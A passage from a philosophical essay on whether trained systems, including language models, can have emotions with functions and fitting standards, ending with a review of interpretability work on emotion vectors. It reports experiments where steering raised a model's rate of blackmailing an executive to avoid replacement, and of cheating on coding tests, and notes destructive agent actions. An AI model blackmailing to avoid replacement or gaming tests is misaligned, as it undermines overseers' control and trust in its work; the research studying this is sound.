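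This similarity does not settle whether training can give something a selected-effects function, because such a function depends on how the thing came about. In the example, gradient descent raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.8 because the slope at 0.6 shows that a higher weight would do better. It does this before a weight of 0.8 has made any predictions, which is less like selection than like an engineer calculating that a beam needs to be thicker.

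The case for selection is stronger once the weight is close to 1. The slope is then almost zero, so training barely changes the weight, whereas it would alter one that predicted badly. The weight therefore persists because of what it does. Butlin likewise describes training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that have the wrong ones. Following Shea, Butlin treats learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection, since both can build complex abilities that reliably bring about certain outcomes. On this view, a weight can get a function from training even if it had no rivals.

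Garson's definition is harder to satisfy because it requires a population, and one weight is not a population. A large network has many weights of the same type, and they affect one another. If some of them already produce the right answer, there is little error left to change the rest. We could perhaps call the remaining error a shared resource. But training usually changes the values of the weights that lose this competition rather than eliminating them. Some training procedures come closer to Garson's definition because they also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so weights that do nothing to reduce the loss fade towards zero.

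All sides can agree that parts of a trained network persist because they lowered error. On Butlin's view, that is enough to give those parts a function, but on Kingsbury's it isn't, because nothing copied the successful parts. On Garson's view, it depends on the details of the training. So someone who rejects the second premise of the historical obstacle, that only biological evolution can give fear its function, needs either one of the more permissive theories of function or a training procedure that involves real competition.

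### Prediction, reward and goals

Even if training confers functions, different kinds may confer different ones. In *supervised learning*, the system is given the correct answer for each input. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. After each training image, the training procedure uses the correct label to adjust the network's weights. The network's answer doesn't affect which image comes next.

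In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a reward, which may be zero, and its output affects its next input. Butlin's example is a network that learned to play Atari games, with changes in the score as its reward. It estimates how much reward will eventually follow from an action *a* in a situation *s*, written Q(*s*, *a*), and corrects this estimate in proportion to:

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

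Here R is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening a door brings no immediate reward but leads to treasure. The system's current estimates are 10 for picking up the treasure and 0 for opening the door, and γ is 0.9. The formula then gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for opening the door goes up, and the system learns to open it because of the treasure it leads to.

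Butlin argues that parts of both AlexNet and the game-player can have functions, but that only the game-player has goals. Its training is sensitive to how its actions help it do well over a whole episode, whereas each of AlexNet's answers is simply right or wrong.

Behaviour alone does not show whether a system has goals. We could record the game-player's moves and use supervised learning to train a second network to reproduce them. Butlin thinks the copy would have no goals, however well it played, because its training responded only to whether its moves matched the recorded ones. He accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, for the same kind of reason.

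Now suppose the game contains a monster that ends play when it catches the player. The game-player might develop a state that makes it abandon the treasure and flee when the monster appears. Training would have preserved this state because fleeing led to more reward later. The copy would also flee, but training would have preserved its state because that state produced the same moves as the original. On Scarantino's theory, fear gives the goal of safety priority over other goals. If Butlin is right that the copy has no goals, its state can't do this.

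Language models start out more like the copy. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it by or about people who were afraid. Butlin argues that models with only this training are not agents, because during training their predictions do not affect what they read next. But developers often then train them with reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on a whole reply, each word the model produces changes the input for the words that follow and may affect the reward. By Butlin's criteria, a model could acquire goals this way.

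### What training would favour an emotion-like state for

A state that training favoured because it helped predict words may also differ from fear in content. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a version of teleosemantics to Word2Vec, an algorithm that turns words into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. Word2Vec adjusts these numbers so that they help predict which words occur near each other. "Afraid" and "frightened" end up with similar numbers because people use them in similar contexts.

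Mallory argues that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe something and direct what happens next. According to Mallory, embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. The embedding for "danger" would then be about how people use the word, whereas Maya's fear, if it represents anything, is about danger itself.

Large language models may represent more than the next word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that they do more than predict it when they play the board game Othello. A model could likewise have a state that keeps track of whether a character in a story is in danger, because this helps it predict that the character will run. The content of that state would be danger to the character, not to the model. Such a state need not be fear, since a novelist can also keep track of a character's danger without being afraid.

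Natural selection favours only what increases reproduction, but we can still say that fear is for safety, because safety is one of the steps by which fear increased reproduction. Fear made animals flee, fleeing kept them safe, and safe animals left more offspring. If only the end result counted, nothing would ever have the function of fear. Training similarly favours only what reduces loss or increases reward, so we should look at the steps by which a trained state reduced loss, and not just at the loss itself.

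Training favoured the state that tracks a character's danger because it made words such as "ran" more likely, which improved the model's predictions. The model's own safety played no part in this, nor would it for any other internal state that corresponds to the concept of fear and that training favoured only because it helped to predict text. If training instead rewarded a chatbot for replies that people liked, a state that made it apologise after a complaint might have the function of pleasing the people who rate it. That is not obviously the function of guilt, which on Scarantino's account is to make up for having done something wrong.

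The game-player comes closer, because staying out of the monster's reach is one of the steps that led to its reward. But getting caught doesn't damage the network, which just starts another game. A robot would come closer still if falls could break it and its training favoured a state that made it stop whatever it was doing at the edge of a drop. This state would have helped the robot earn reward by keeping it intact. If training can confer functions at all, it could give this state a function very like that of fear.

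## Can an emotion be mistaken if no selected function sets the standard?

Suppose a robot trained to stop at the edge of a drop stops one day at a dark rug. It seems to have made a mistake. If training can confer functions, the state that made the robot stop has the function of preventing falls, because training favoured it for doing so. The robot was mistaken because there was no drop at the rug. Defenders of selected effects doubt that anyone can explain such a mistake, or a man's terror of a harmless spider, without appealing to a history of selection or training.

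People criticise one another's emotions without knowing anything about how emotions evolved. We tell a frightened friend that the spider can't hurt him, or an angry one that nobody wronged her. Philosophers call the standard behind such remarks *fittingness*. An emotion is fitting if its object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear fits a shark swimming beside you because the shark is dangerous, and anger fits somebody who has wronged you.

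### Funny, kind and wise

In a 2000 paper that *The good fit* (Yao 2023) calls "now-canonical", the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished fittingness from other ways an emotion can be appropriate. Suppose a colleague tells a witty but sexist joke. Laughing may be unkind to the people the joke demeans, and it may be unwise because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who see you laugh may think worse of you. Neither of these reasons against laughing shows that the joke isn't funny.

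D'Arms and Jacobson say that someone commits the *moralistic fallacy* if they infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong or vicious to feel it. In one of their examples, a widowed parent's grief will harm the children. Perhaps the parent ought not to grieve, but that would not show that the death isn't sad. They compare fit to the truth of a belief, since a belief can be true even if it hurts everyone around you.

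Benefits are no better than harms as a guide to whether an emotion is fitting. Hooker (2024) describes a vain demon who threatens to torture us. If admiring him would appease him, we might have an excellent reason to do so, but he is not admirable. In a Stanford Encyclopedia example, a customer who has lost a receipt gets a refund by shouting at a shop clerk, although the clerk has done nothing to deserve the anger. A causal-role theorist therefore can't just replace past usefulness with present usefulness as the standard for when an emotion is mistaken.

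One possible standard, which Richard Brandt suggested in 1946, is that an emotion fits an object if the object would arouse it in an ideal person. D'Arms and Jacobson reply that a brave warrior in a battle that must not be lost may do best to feel no fear, even though the battle is fearsome. They also discuss a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. His guilt does not fit, because he did nothing wrong, but we admire him for feeling it.

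Yao accepts that the harm an emotion does can't make it unfitting, but thinks that character can bear on its fit. On an Aristotelian view, a virtuous person sees things as they are, so feeling an emotion accurately is a moral achievement as well as an intellectual one. If a cruel person delights in someone's pain, we may criticise the delight as vicious and also as a failure to see what the pain is like. This is a good reason to think that some moral criticisms of an emotion bear on its fit. It doesn't help with the warrior's case unless we deny either that he is virtuous or that the battle is fearsome.

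### When function and fit come apart

An emotion can do what selection favoured it for without fitting its object, and it can fit its object without having a selected function.

| | Fits its object | Does not fit its object |
|---|---|---|
| Works as selection built it | Fear of a charging bear | Disgust at clean chocolate shaped like faeces |
| Has no selected function, or fails to work as selection built it | Grief, if it is a byproduct | A phobia of buttons |

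Fear of a bear is fitting because the bear is dangerous. The fear also gets you away from the bear, and selection favoured fear because it had this kind of effect. Function and fit are easy to confuse because they coincide in cases like this, but the fear would still be fitting if bears had first appeared last week, too recently for selection to have shaped our response to them.

Avoiding anything that looked like faeces protected our ancestors from disease and had little downside, so a mechanism that rejects harmless chocolate because it looks like faeces may be working as it was selected to work. But if disgust presents its object as contaminated, disgust at the chocolate does not fit its object.

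An unfitting emotion may still be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes fit from *warrant*, which depends on the evidence. If marine biologists steer a realistic model shark towards you, your fear is warranted but unfitting. Your disgust at the chocolate is also warranted but unfitting if you don't know it is chocolate. If you watched the cook make it, your disgust is neither fitting nor warranted, and it conflicts with what you believe.

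Someone might object that disgust is not about contamination, and that a revolting shape is enough to merit it. This objection does not apply to fear of a tree that could have hidden a leopard but doesn't. The rule that makes you avoid such trees is working well, even though this tree is not dangerous.

Grief over the death of someone you loved is fitting because you have suffered a terrible loss. Whether grief has a selected function is much less certain. If Nesse is right that it does, grief belongs in the top row of the table, but it is equally fitting either way.

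An emotion that certainly has a selected function but is malfunctioning can also take grief's place in the table. Suppose a brain injury has left someone terrified of everything, even kettles. Their terror fits when a bear charges, just as a fire alarm that has jammed on is correct when the house happens to be burning.

Fear of buttons does not fit, because buttons are not dangerous. Whether it is also a malfunction depends on how it began. If the person nearly choked on a button as a small child, the mechanism that taught them to fear buttons may have worked as it should. The phobia would then be unfitting without being a malfunction, like the disgust at chocolate. If it arose without such an experience, it is a better candidate for a malfunction. We can tell whether the fear fits by examining buttons, but to tell whether anything has malfunctioned we need to know about the person's past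 and perhaps how fear evolved.

A causal-role theorist can therefore say that the phobia is mistaken because the person is afraid of something harmless, without claiming that anything has malfunctioned.

### Does history return through content?

This answer assumes that fear should be judged by whether its object is dangerous. Buttons also aren't funny, but nobody thinks fear of them is mistaken for that reason. Danger is the relevant standard because fear is about danger, and many philosophers think fear is about danger because of what selection favoured it for. If they are right, the causal-role theorist's standard depends on evolutionary history.

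Pineda (2012) reports Prinz's evolutionary argument that fear represents danger and not just changes in our bodies. If fear represented only those changes, we could not explain why it helped our ancestors survive, since a pounding heart would be little reason to run from a bear.

Carolyn Price ties correctness to function in more detail. Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*, adapts Millikan's theory and holds that a state represents some condition C if it meets two requirements:

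- The mechanisms that produce the state have the function of ensuring a certain response whenever C obtains.
- The state *normally* carries the information that C obtains.

"Normally" here does not mean "usually". A state is behaving normally if it behaves as earlier states of its kind did when their behaviour helped to explain why the kind persisted. Carrying information is also undemanding. A state S carries the information that C has occurred if C has in fact occurred and S makes C more likely than it would otherwise be:

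P(C | S) > P(C)

Suppose a leopard is present on one in 1,000 of your walks, but on one in 50 of the walks when you feel afraid, which is 20 times the overall rate. When a leopard is there, your fear carries the information that you are in danger, but on the other 49 of every 50 fearful walks it is mistaken. Price can therefore accept that an emotion is mistaken most of the time, provided that it was sometimes right in the past and that being right helped.

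Price's account can also explain why different states have different standards. Annie comes home irritable and snaps at her colleague Bill for telephoning about work. Her anger represents Bill as having acted offensively, so it is mistaken if he hasn't. Price suggests that her irritable mood has a different function, to prepare her for offences that may be coming. It represents offences as more likely than usual. If Annie is irritable because her difficult father is about to ring, the mood may be correct even if he turns out to be charming. If she is irritable because she drank too much coffee, it is probably an illusion.

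Price also compares waking in a panic about nothing in particular with being terrified of a pipe cleaner without knowing why. Fear normally identifies the threat, which lets us draw on what we know about threats of that kind, but these fears do not. On Price's view, the button phobia may therefore have two faults: it represents a harmless thing as a threat, and it fails to specify what the threat is.

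If Price is right, function and fit can still differ, as they do in the table. Selection makes danger the standard for fear, but whether a particular button is dangerous depends on the button. However, a creature with no history of selection or learning, such as Swampman, would have no standard to meet. Its terror at its first bear would be neither fitting nor unfitting, even if the bear were dangerous.

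In a note, Price allows that much of what she says could also fit a causal-functionalist theory, on which a state's content depends on its causes and effects. She does not claim to have shown that content requires history.

Morag (2017), in *The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion*, argues against the idea that emotions track dangers, wrongs and the like, finding too little scientific evidence for it and doubting it even for fear of bears. This is less damaging to Price than it sounds, since Price needs fear to have tracked danger only some of the time. But Morag also concludes that emotions are often unfitting. If we can judge an emotion unfitting without supposing that its function is to track anything, the standard may not come from a tracking function.

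### Finding the standard in human responses

D'Arms and Jacobson look for the standard in human psychology. Their book *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023) is about values such as the funny, the disgusting and the fearsome. According to Olson's (2023) review, they think we can understand these values only through emotional responses. But a joke is funny if it merits amusement, not just because people laugh at it. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, to call something funny is to endorse amusement at it, not to predict that people will be amused.

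D'Arms and Jacobson defend the claim that anger is sometimes fitting by arguing that anger reflects a deep and wide human concern. A concern is *deep* if people could not get rid of it, or could do so only with great sacrifice. It is *wide* if it shows up in many of our commitments and tendencies, not just in one emotion. For instance, people care about how others treat them and why, and this concern affects much more than when they get angry. Both conditions describe what people are like now. Evolution may explain why we have these concerns, but we could establish that we have them without knowing anything about evolution.

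D'Arms and Jacobson's treatment of guilt shows how their approach differs from starting with a selected function. Agamemnon sacrificed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could succeed at Troy. Suppose he morally ought to have done this. They think guilt still fits, because he betrayed her, and conclude that guilt can fit a personal betrayal as well as a moral wrong. On Scarantino's theory, which links guilt to moral transgressions, we would have to ask what selection favoured guilt for. Olson suggests a simpler answer, that the betrayal was wrong in one respect even if the sacrifice was right overall.

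Olson's more serious objection is that hostility to strangers may also be deep and wide, yet that would not make it fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies. Olson asks why it could not undermine anger too, and complains that it remains unclear what fittingness is. *The alchemists* (2025) questions whether the theory can treat the same values as both fundamental and grounded in facts about our sentiments.

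Berker's *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025) challenges D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that we can't say what makes fear, pride or amusement fitting without referring to our responses. What makes fear fitting seems the easiest to describe without them, since we can say that a bear is likely to injure you without mentioning fear. But if danger doesn't depend on our responses, we again need to explain why it is the standard for fear, and selection is one possible explanation.

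### Taking fittingness as basic

Another option is to leave fittingness unexplained. Achs and Na'aman, in *The Subtleties of Fit*, discuss the widely accepted principle that a joke is amusing if and only if it is fitting to be amused by it, and that an act is regrettable if and only if it is fitting to regret it. Supporters of the "fittingness first" approach build on such principles and use fit to explain other evaluative notions, rather than the reverse. On this view, a charging bear merits fear, and asking what makes fear the right response to danger is like asking what makes evidence a reason for belief.

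Someone who defines fear by its causal role could add this notion of fit to their definition without mentioning evolution, and Swampman's fear of the bear would be fitting. But the notion doesn't determine which states are fear, so the definition would still have to do that. It also doesn't explain the connection between fear and danger, which is what Price tries to explain.

### Finding the standard in what an emotion does

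A causal-role theorist would ideally explain the connection by what fear does now. The *attitudinal theory* of Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni attempts something like this, and its explanation doesn't depend on ancestors. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they think that to fear a dog is to feel your body ready to reduce the dog's likely impact on it, for example by fighting or striking first. To be in this state is to treat the dog as dangerous, so the fear is correct only if the dog is dangerous.

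The encyclopedia describes several objections. One is that the readiness to act may not be specific enough to determine which emotion you have, or which standard applies. You might also want to reduce a dog's impact on your body because it is slimy and disgusts you, or because it is fragile and you pity it. Another objection is that some emotions don't seem to prepare us to do anything in particular. D'Arms and Jacobson, who also explain many emotions by their goals, admit that it is hard to find a goal for joy or sorrow. This makes grief, which can clearly be fitting, a difficult case for this approach.

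Fear is an easier case, but the theorist still has to describe its role in general terms. The same kind of state makes a person back away from cliffs, run from dogs and refuse to wear clothes with buttons. In each case, it makes them put protecting themselves ahead of everything else. Protecting yourself is pointless when nothing threatens you, so a fear of buttons is mistaken by the standard of what fear makes people do. If the theorist described the phobia's role only as keeping someone away from buttons, the phobia would succeed every time and there would be no mistake to explain.

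This answer doesn't rely on how fear typically turns out. Even if most fears of trees are false alarms, running away from a safe tree is still pointless. But the answer assumes that we can describe what people do out of fear as protecting themselves, and not just as moving away from things. A defender of selected effects will say that only a history of selection justifies this description. The causal-role theorist can answer that the description predicts more of what frightened people do. They also freeze, hide behind a door or put on a helmet, and all of these actions would reduce a threat if there were one.

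In *Affective Engagement*, Pål Wallin abandons the idea that a fitting emotion represents its object accurately. On this view, emotions express our cares and commitments, and whether an emotion is fitting depends on everything the particular person cares about and is committed to. This helps explain why the same death can merit years of grief from a widow and very little from a stranger. It is less helpful with the phobia, because someone may care enormously about avoiding buttons and we would still want to say that their terror is a mistake.

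### What would fit a machine?

Researchers have found internal representations of emotion concepts in language models. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) compares these with beliefs, using four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for treating a model's internal state as a genuine representation. The state should be accurate, fit with related states, work the same way across topics and affect what the model does. Zare finds strong evidence that the emotion representations affect behaviour, but thinks accuracy has no direct equivalent for them. The nearest equivalent is whether the state is appropriate to the situation that produced it, which Zare regards as a question of norms rather than fact.

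That contrast is too sharp for fear, though it suits amusement and shame better. Whether a bear is likely to injure you is a matter of fact, even if it takes a further judgement to say that likely injury merits fear.

We also have to know whose emotion we are assessing. If a model represents a character in a story as terrified of buttons, and the character is, the representation is accurate even though the character's terror is unfitting. A model's own fear would be fitting only if something threatened the model. Zare argues that a system has stakes of its own only if some of its internal variables really affect whether it can keep operating. One example is an agent with a computing allowance that can run out. If running out would harm the agent, and it received a false message that the allowance was almost gone, a fear-like response would be warranted but unfitting, like fear of the model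 shark.

Zare takes the missing standard from Aristotle, for whom virtue includes feeling the right things, towards the right objects, at the right times. Meeting this standard may not be the same as having a fitting emotion. A rescue robot in a burning building might do its job better without any fear-like state, even though such a state would fit because the fire could destroy the robot. The warrior, too, may do better without fear. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, "appropriate" has two meanings here, and training the robot to be in the most useful state is not the same as training it to have fitting emotions.

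Sentimentalism raises a different problem. According to the publisher's description of *Rational Sentimentalism*, sentimental values provide reasons to humans, "if not to all rational agents". If a system shared none of our deep and wide concerns, it might have states resembling shame or amusement, but our standards for those emotions might not apply to them. This would depend on the concerns the system has now, so the lack of an evolutionary past would not exclude a system that acquired them through training.

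Zare argues that researchers can't discover the standard, whatever it is, by examining a model's internal activity. They must first decide what counts as responding well in a given context *c*. They can then identify the set of internal states that produce such responses, which Zare calls V(*c*), and measure how far the model's actual state is from that set. Zare also distinguishes the context itself from the system's estimate of it, written *ĉ*. A robot that stops at the dark rug because it mistakes the rug for a drop has a perceptual problem, whereas one that recognises the rug and stops anyway has something more like a phobia.

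## Do language models have states that play the causal role of emotions?

If a state can be fear because of what it does now, researchers can test whether a language model has such a state. They have a big advantage over people who study flies, because they can read and change any number inside a model. But a language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing about emotions, so it can describe terror convincingly whether or not it has a state that works like terror. Its reports about its own emotions are therefore poor evidence, and researchers have to look inside it.

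In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had reason to expect emotion-like states. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing a writer's emotions helps a model predict text. When developers later train the model to act as a helpful assistant, what it has learned about human emotions may affect how it behaves.

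### Finding the emotion vectors

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity at that point. An *emotion vector* is a direction in this activity that corresponds to an emotion concept.

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories in all. Their instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought. The team then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion *e* is the average activity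 in stories about *e* minus the average for all the emotions:

v(*e*) = m(*e*) − m

If the activity were just two numbers that averaged (3, 1) in stories about fear and (1, 1) overall, the vector for fear would be (2, 0). The team also removed from each vector the main patterns of variation they found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. At a strength of 0.05, the change is 5 per cent of the activity's usual size.

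### Meaning or wording?

Frightening stories may share a vocabulary even when they contain no emotion words, so the vectors might respond only to wording. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues used pairs of almost identical messages. In one pair, a cheerful user says their pain has gone since they took Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one version and a dangerous 8,000 in the other. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. It could not have been reflecting the user's mood, because the user said they felt great. In another test, users said either that they were feeling an emotion or that they were not. Early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases, but in later layers the response almost disappeared when the user denied having the emotion.

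Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested six smaller models on 96 short scenes without emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photograph and a small urn. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity distinguished these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. The classifiers gave equally vivid neutral stories an average 4 per cent probability of being emotional, so they were not just detecting vivid writing. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder. Scores were 1 to 7 per cent lower than for texts with emotion words, and the drops were smaller in the larger models. This suggests that the models can detect emotional meaning without keywords, but that keywords help to tell one emotion from another.

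A classifier that seems to detect grief might be detecting something that often goes with grief, such as death. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, separated the activity of three models into features that are easier to interpret. Features for topics and situations appeared in earlier layers than features for emotions. They suggest that other researchers who detected emotions in the middle layers were probably detecting concepts that correlate with emotions. Keeman reduced this risk by using three topics for each emotion, so that grief could follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship.

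All of this concerns how models represent emotions in text. A model can represent an emotion without having one, so a causal-role theorist also needs to know what the representations do.

### What happens when researchers change the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues first measured the model's preferences. They described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. From these they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

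They then measured the vectors while the model read about each activity. The correlation between an activity's rating and the vector's activation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". This could just mean that attractive activities have pleasant descriptions, so the team also steered the model, at a strength of 0.5, while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77 per cent of choices against one it used to tie with, and an activity that lost 303 would win about 15 per cent. Across the 35 vectors the team steered with, those whose activation had correlated more strongly with the ratings also changed the ratings more.

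Other experiments tested whether the vectors affect misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, it has to write code that passes tests it cannot pass honestly, and it sometimes cheats by writing code that passes them without solving the general problem.

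| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on one programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Across seven programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with equally strong steering towards it.

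When the team steered the model towards "desperate", it cheated, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. When they steered it away from "calm", it also cheated, but interrupted itself and wrote in capitals. The vectors can therefore change what a model does without changing its tone.

In *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025), Wang and colleagues gave a small Llama model texts without emotion words, got it to respond with different emotions, and traced the differences to particular components. By adjusting these "emotion circuits", they could make the model express any of six basic emotions more than 99 per cent of the time, without asking for one in the prompt. This is good evidence that an identifiable mechanism inside the model produces emotional expression. But an actor can sound angry without being inclined to do what angry people do, so the experiments on choices and cheating are more relevant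 to whether a model has a state with the causal role of an emotion.

### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has *functional emotions*. They mean that it expresses itself and behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help to produce this behaviour. "Functional" here refers to causal roles, so the claim does not depend on whether training favoured these representations for any particular effect.

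They do not claim that the model feels anything, or that its mechanisms resemble those in a human brain. They also point out that the model has no heartbeat or hormones, and that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories. This leaves open whose emotion a vector would be. They expect the model to represent hunger and tiredness too, but chose to study emotions because these seem to affect the assistant's behaviour more often.

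The neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends this use of the word in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*. A person who remembers something usually has an experience, but we also say that a laptop has memory, meaning only that it can store and retrieve information. Rust thinks we can talk about emotions the same way if we ask what they do for the system. In her example of a useful effect, "desperate" became active during a long programming session as the model detected how much of its token allowance it had used, and it chose to be more efficient.

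That example shows only a correlation, because nobody changed the vector to see whether the model would still have economised. The blackmail experiment provides better evidence of a useful effect. When the team suppressed the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral doubts, which suggests that its usual level of nervousness helps to restrain it.

### Scoring the model on the emotion primitives

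A model's own reports are poor evidence, so the four emotion primitives that Anderson and Adolphs proposed for animals are a reasonable place to start.

The largest source of variation among the 171 vectors correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant each emotion is. Other models have a similar structure. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two other models.

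But this is weak evidence of valence in the sense that matters for animals. Hollowell found much of the structure in the numbers that represent individual words before the model has processed any context, so it may mainly reflect how people use emotion words. The preference experiment is closer to the tests in which an animal seeks out or avoids a chamber, since steering changed what the model chose. However, the team steered the model as it read the descriptions, so steering toward "blissful" may have made an activity seem more pleasant without putting the model in any state of its own. The activities were also hypothetical, so the model never had to carry one out.

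The model does well on **scalability**. Its "terrified" vector responded to the size of the dose, and the rate of cheating rose with the strength of steering. The kind of behaviour could also change, as when an octopus stops hiding and jets away. Mild steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair as a threat. But strong steering may push a model's activity outside its normal range, so we can't assume that the model would ever reach this state without steering.

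**Generalization.** Many different things activate the same vector. An eviction notice, a series of failed tests and a shrinking token allowance can all activate "desperate", which affects blackmail, cheating and how harshly the model treats users. Adolphs describes this "fan-in/fan-out" pattern. Vectors can also generalise beyond text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that vectors taken from a model's processing of images can make it more likely to predict the matching emotion and less likely, on average, to predict others.

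There is less evidence that a state in a language model carries over from one situation to an unrelated one, as it does when shaken honeybees become pessimistic about an odour. The closest parallel is a 2023 result by Coda-Forno and colleagues, described in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026). They found that inducing anxiety in a language model made it explore more in a game that works like choosing between two slot machines.

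**Persistence** is the hardest feature to score. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. They looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters had emotions that they sometimes hid or had no occasion to express. It picked the right emotion out of 15 for 39 to 83 per cent of new examples, depending on the kind of dialogue, whereas guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so the team suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

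However, a model may not need lasting activity to carry an emotion forward, because a mechanism called *attention* lets it draw on its processing of earlier tokens. In one test, a user says that their marriage has been either really good or really hard, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In later layers, the difference in "happy" activity between the two versions continued at a low level through the identical description and was large just before the model's reply.

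Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found longer-lasting traces in two small models. They could still detect the emotion of the user's message hundreds of tokens later, from the model's activity as it wrote a reply. Traces of anger and fear lasted longest, while those of joy and surprise faded quickly. But this was the user's emotion, and a long sympathetic reply contains plenty of clues to it.

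It is unclear whether any of this is persistence in the relevant sense. A fly stays away from its food after the shadow has gone, so something inside the fly must explain the delay. A model still has access to the text that set off its reaction, and may react again at every token, like someone who keeps rereading an upsetting letter. But attention draws on the stored results of processing the text, which makes it more like remembering the letter, and remembering an upsetting letter can keep a person angry for hours.

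A causal-role theorist has little reason to require continuous activity like that in the mouse's hypothalamus, because different mechanisms can play the same role. The effects need only outlast the situation. Researchers could test this by telling a model that a threat is over, giving it an unrelated task, and checking whether it is still unusually cautious. In one programming transcript, activation of "desperate" fell once the cheating solution passed the tests, partly returned while the model checked its work, and then fell again. This is some evidence of a state that fades when a problem is solved, but it does not show that the state ever affected anything else, so the model currently meets the persistence criterion only partially at most.

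### Do the vectors only change the output?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the core functions of emotions are to interpret situations and to reorganise how a creature processes information in response. They do not require an emotion to involve a body or a conscious feeling. They accept that the model does some of this interpreting, but they doubt that a consistent vector for fear is evidence of fear, because human brain activity varies a great deal between people and between episodes of the same emotion.

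This doubt is not very damaging, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and we can average episodes no matter how much they differ. A causal-role definition also does not specify how similar the states that play a role must be.

Their objection about reorganisation is more serious. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they become motivated to escape. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing like this happens in the model, because each step of its processing has a fixed structure. On their view, the vectors influence the model's output just as any other feature of the context does.

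A model's *attention* could change even though its structure is fixed. A brain's wiring also hardly changes in a moment of fear, though its activity does. A model's activity determines how much weight it gives each earlier token, so a change in activity could redirect its attention. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that a small Llama model, while writing its reply, gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as other words. This shows that emotional words attract attention, but Goldenberg and Gross would want to see a fear-like state make the model attend more to threats and less to everything else.

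As for *speed*, a model cannot process a single token faster, but it can write more or less reasoning before it acts. There is evidence that emotion vectors affect how much it reasons in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic described in April 2026. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that steering this model with negative emotion vectors made it stop and think and reduced destructive actions, while positive vectors made such actions more common. Human fear often speeds decisions up, so the direction of the effect may differ between the model and humans.

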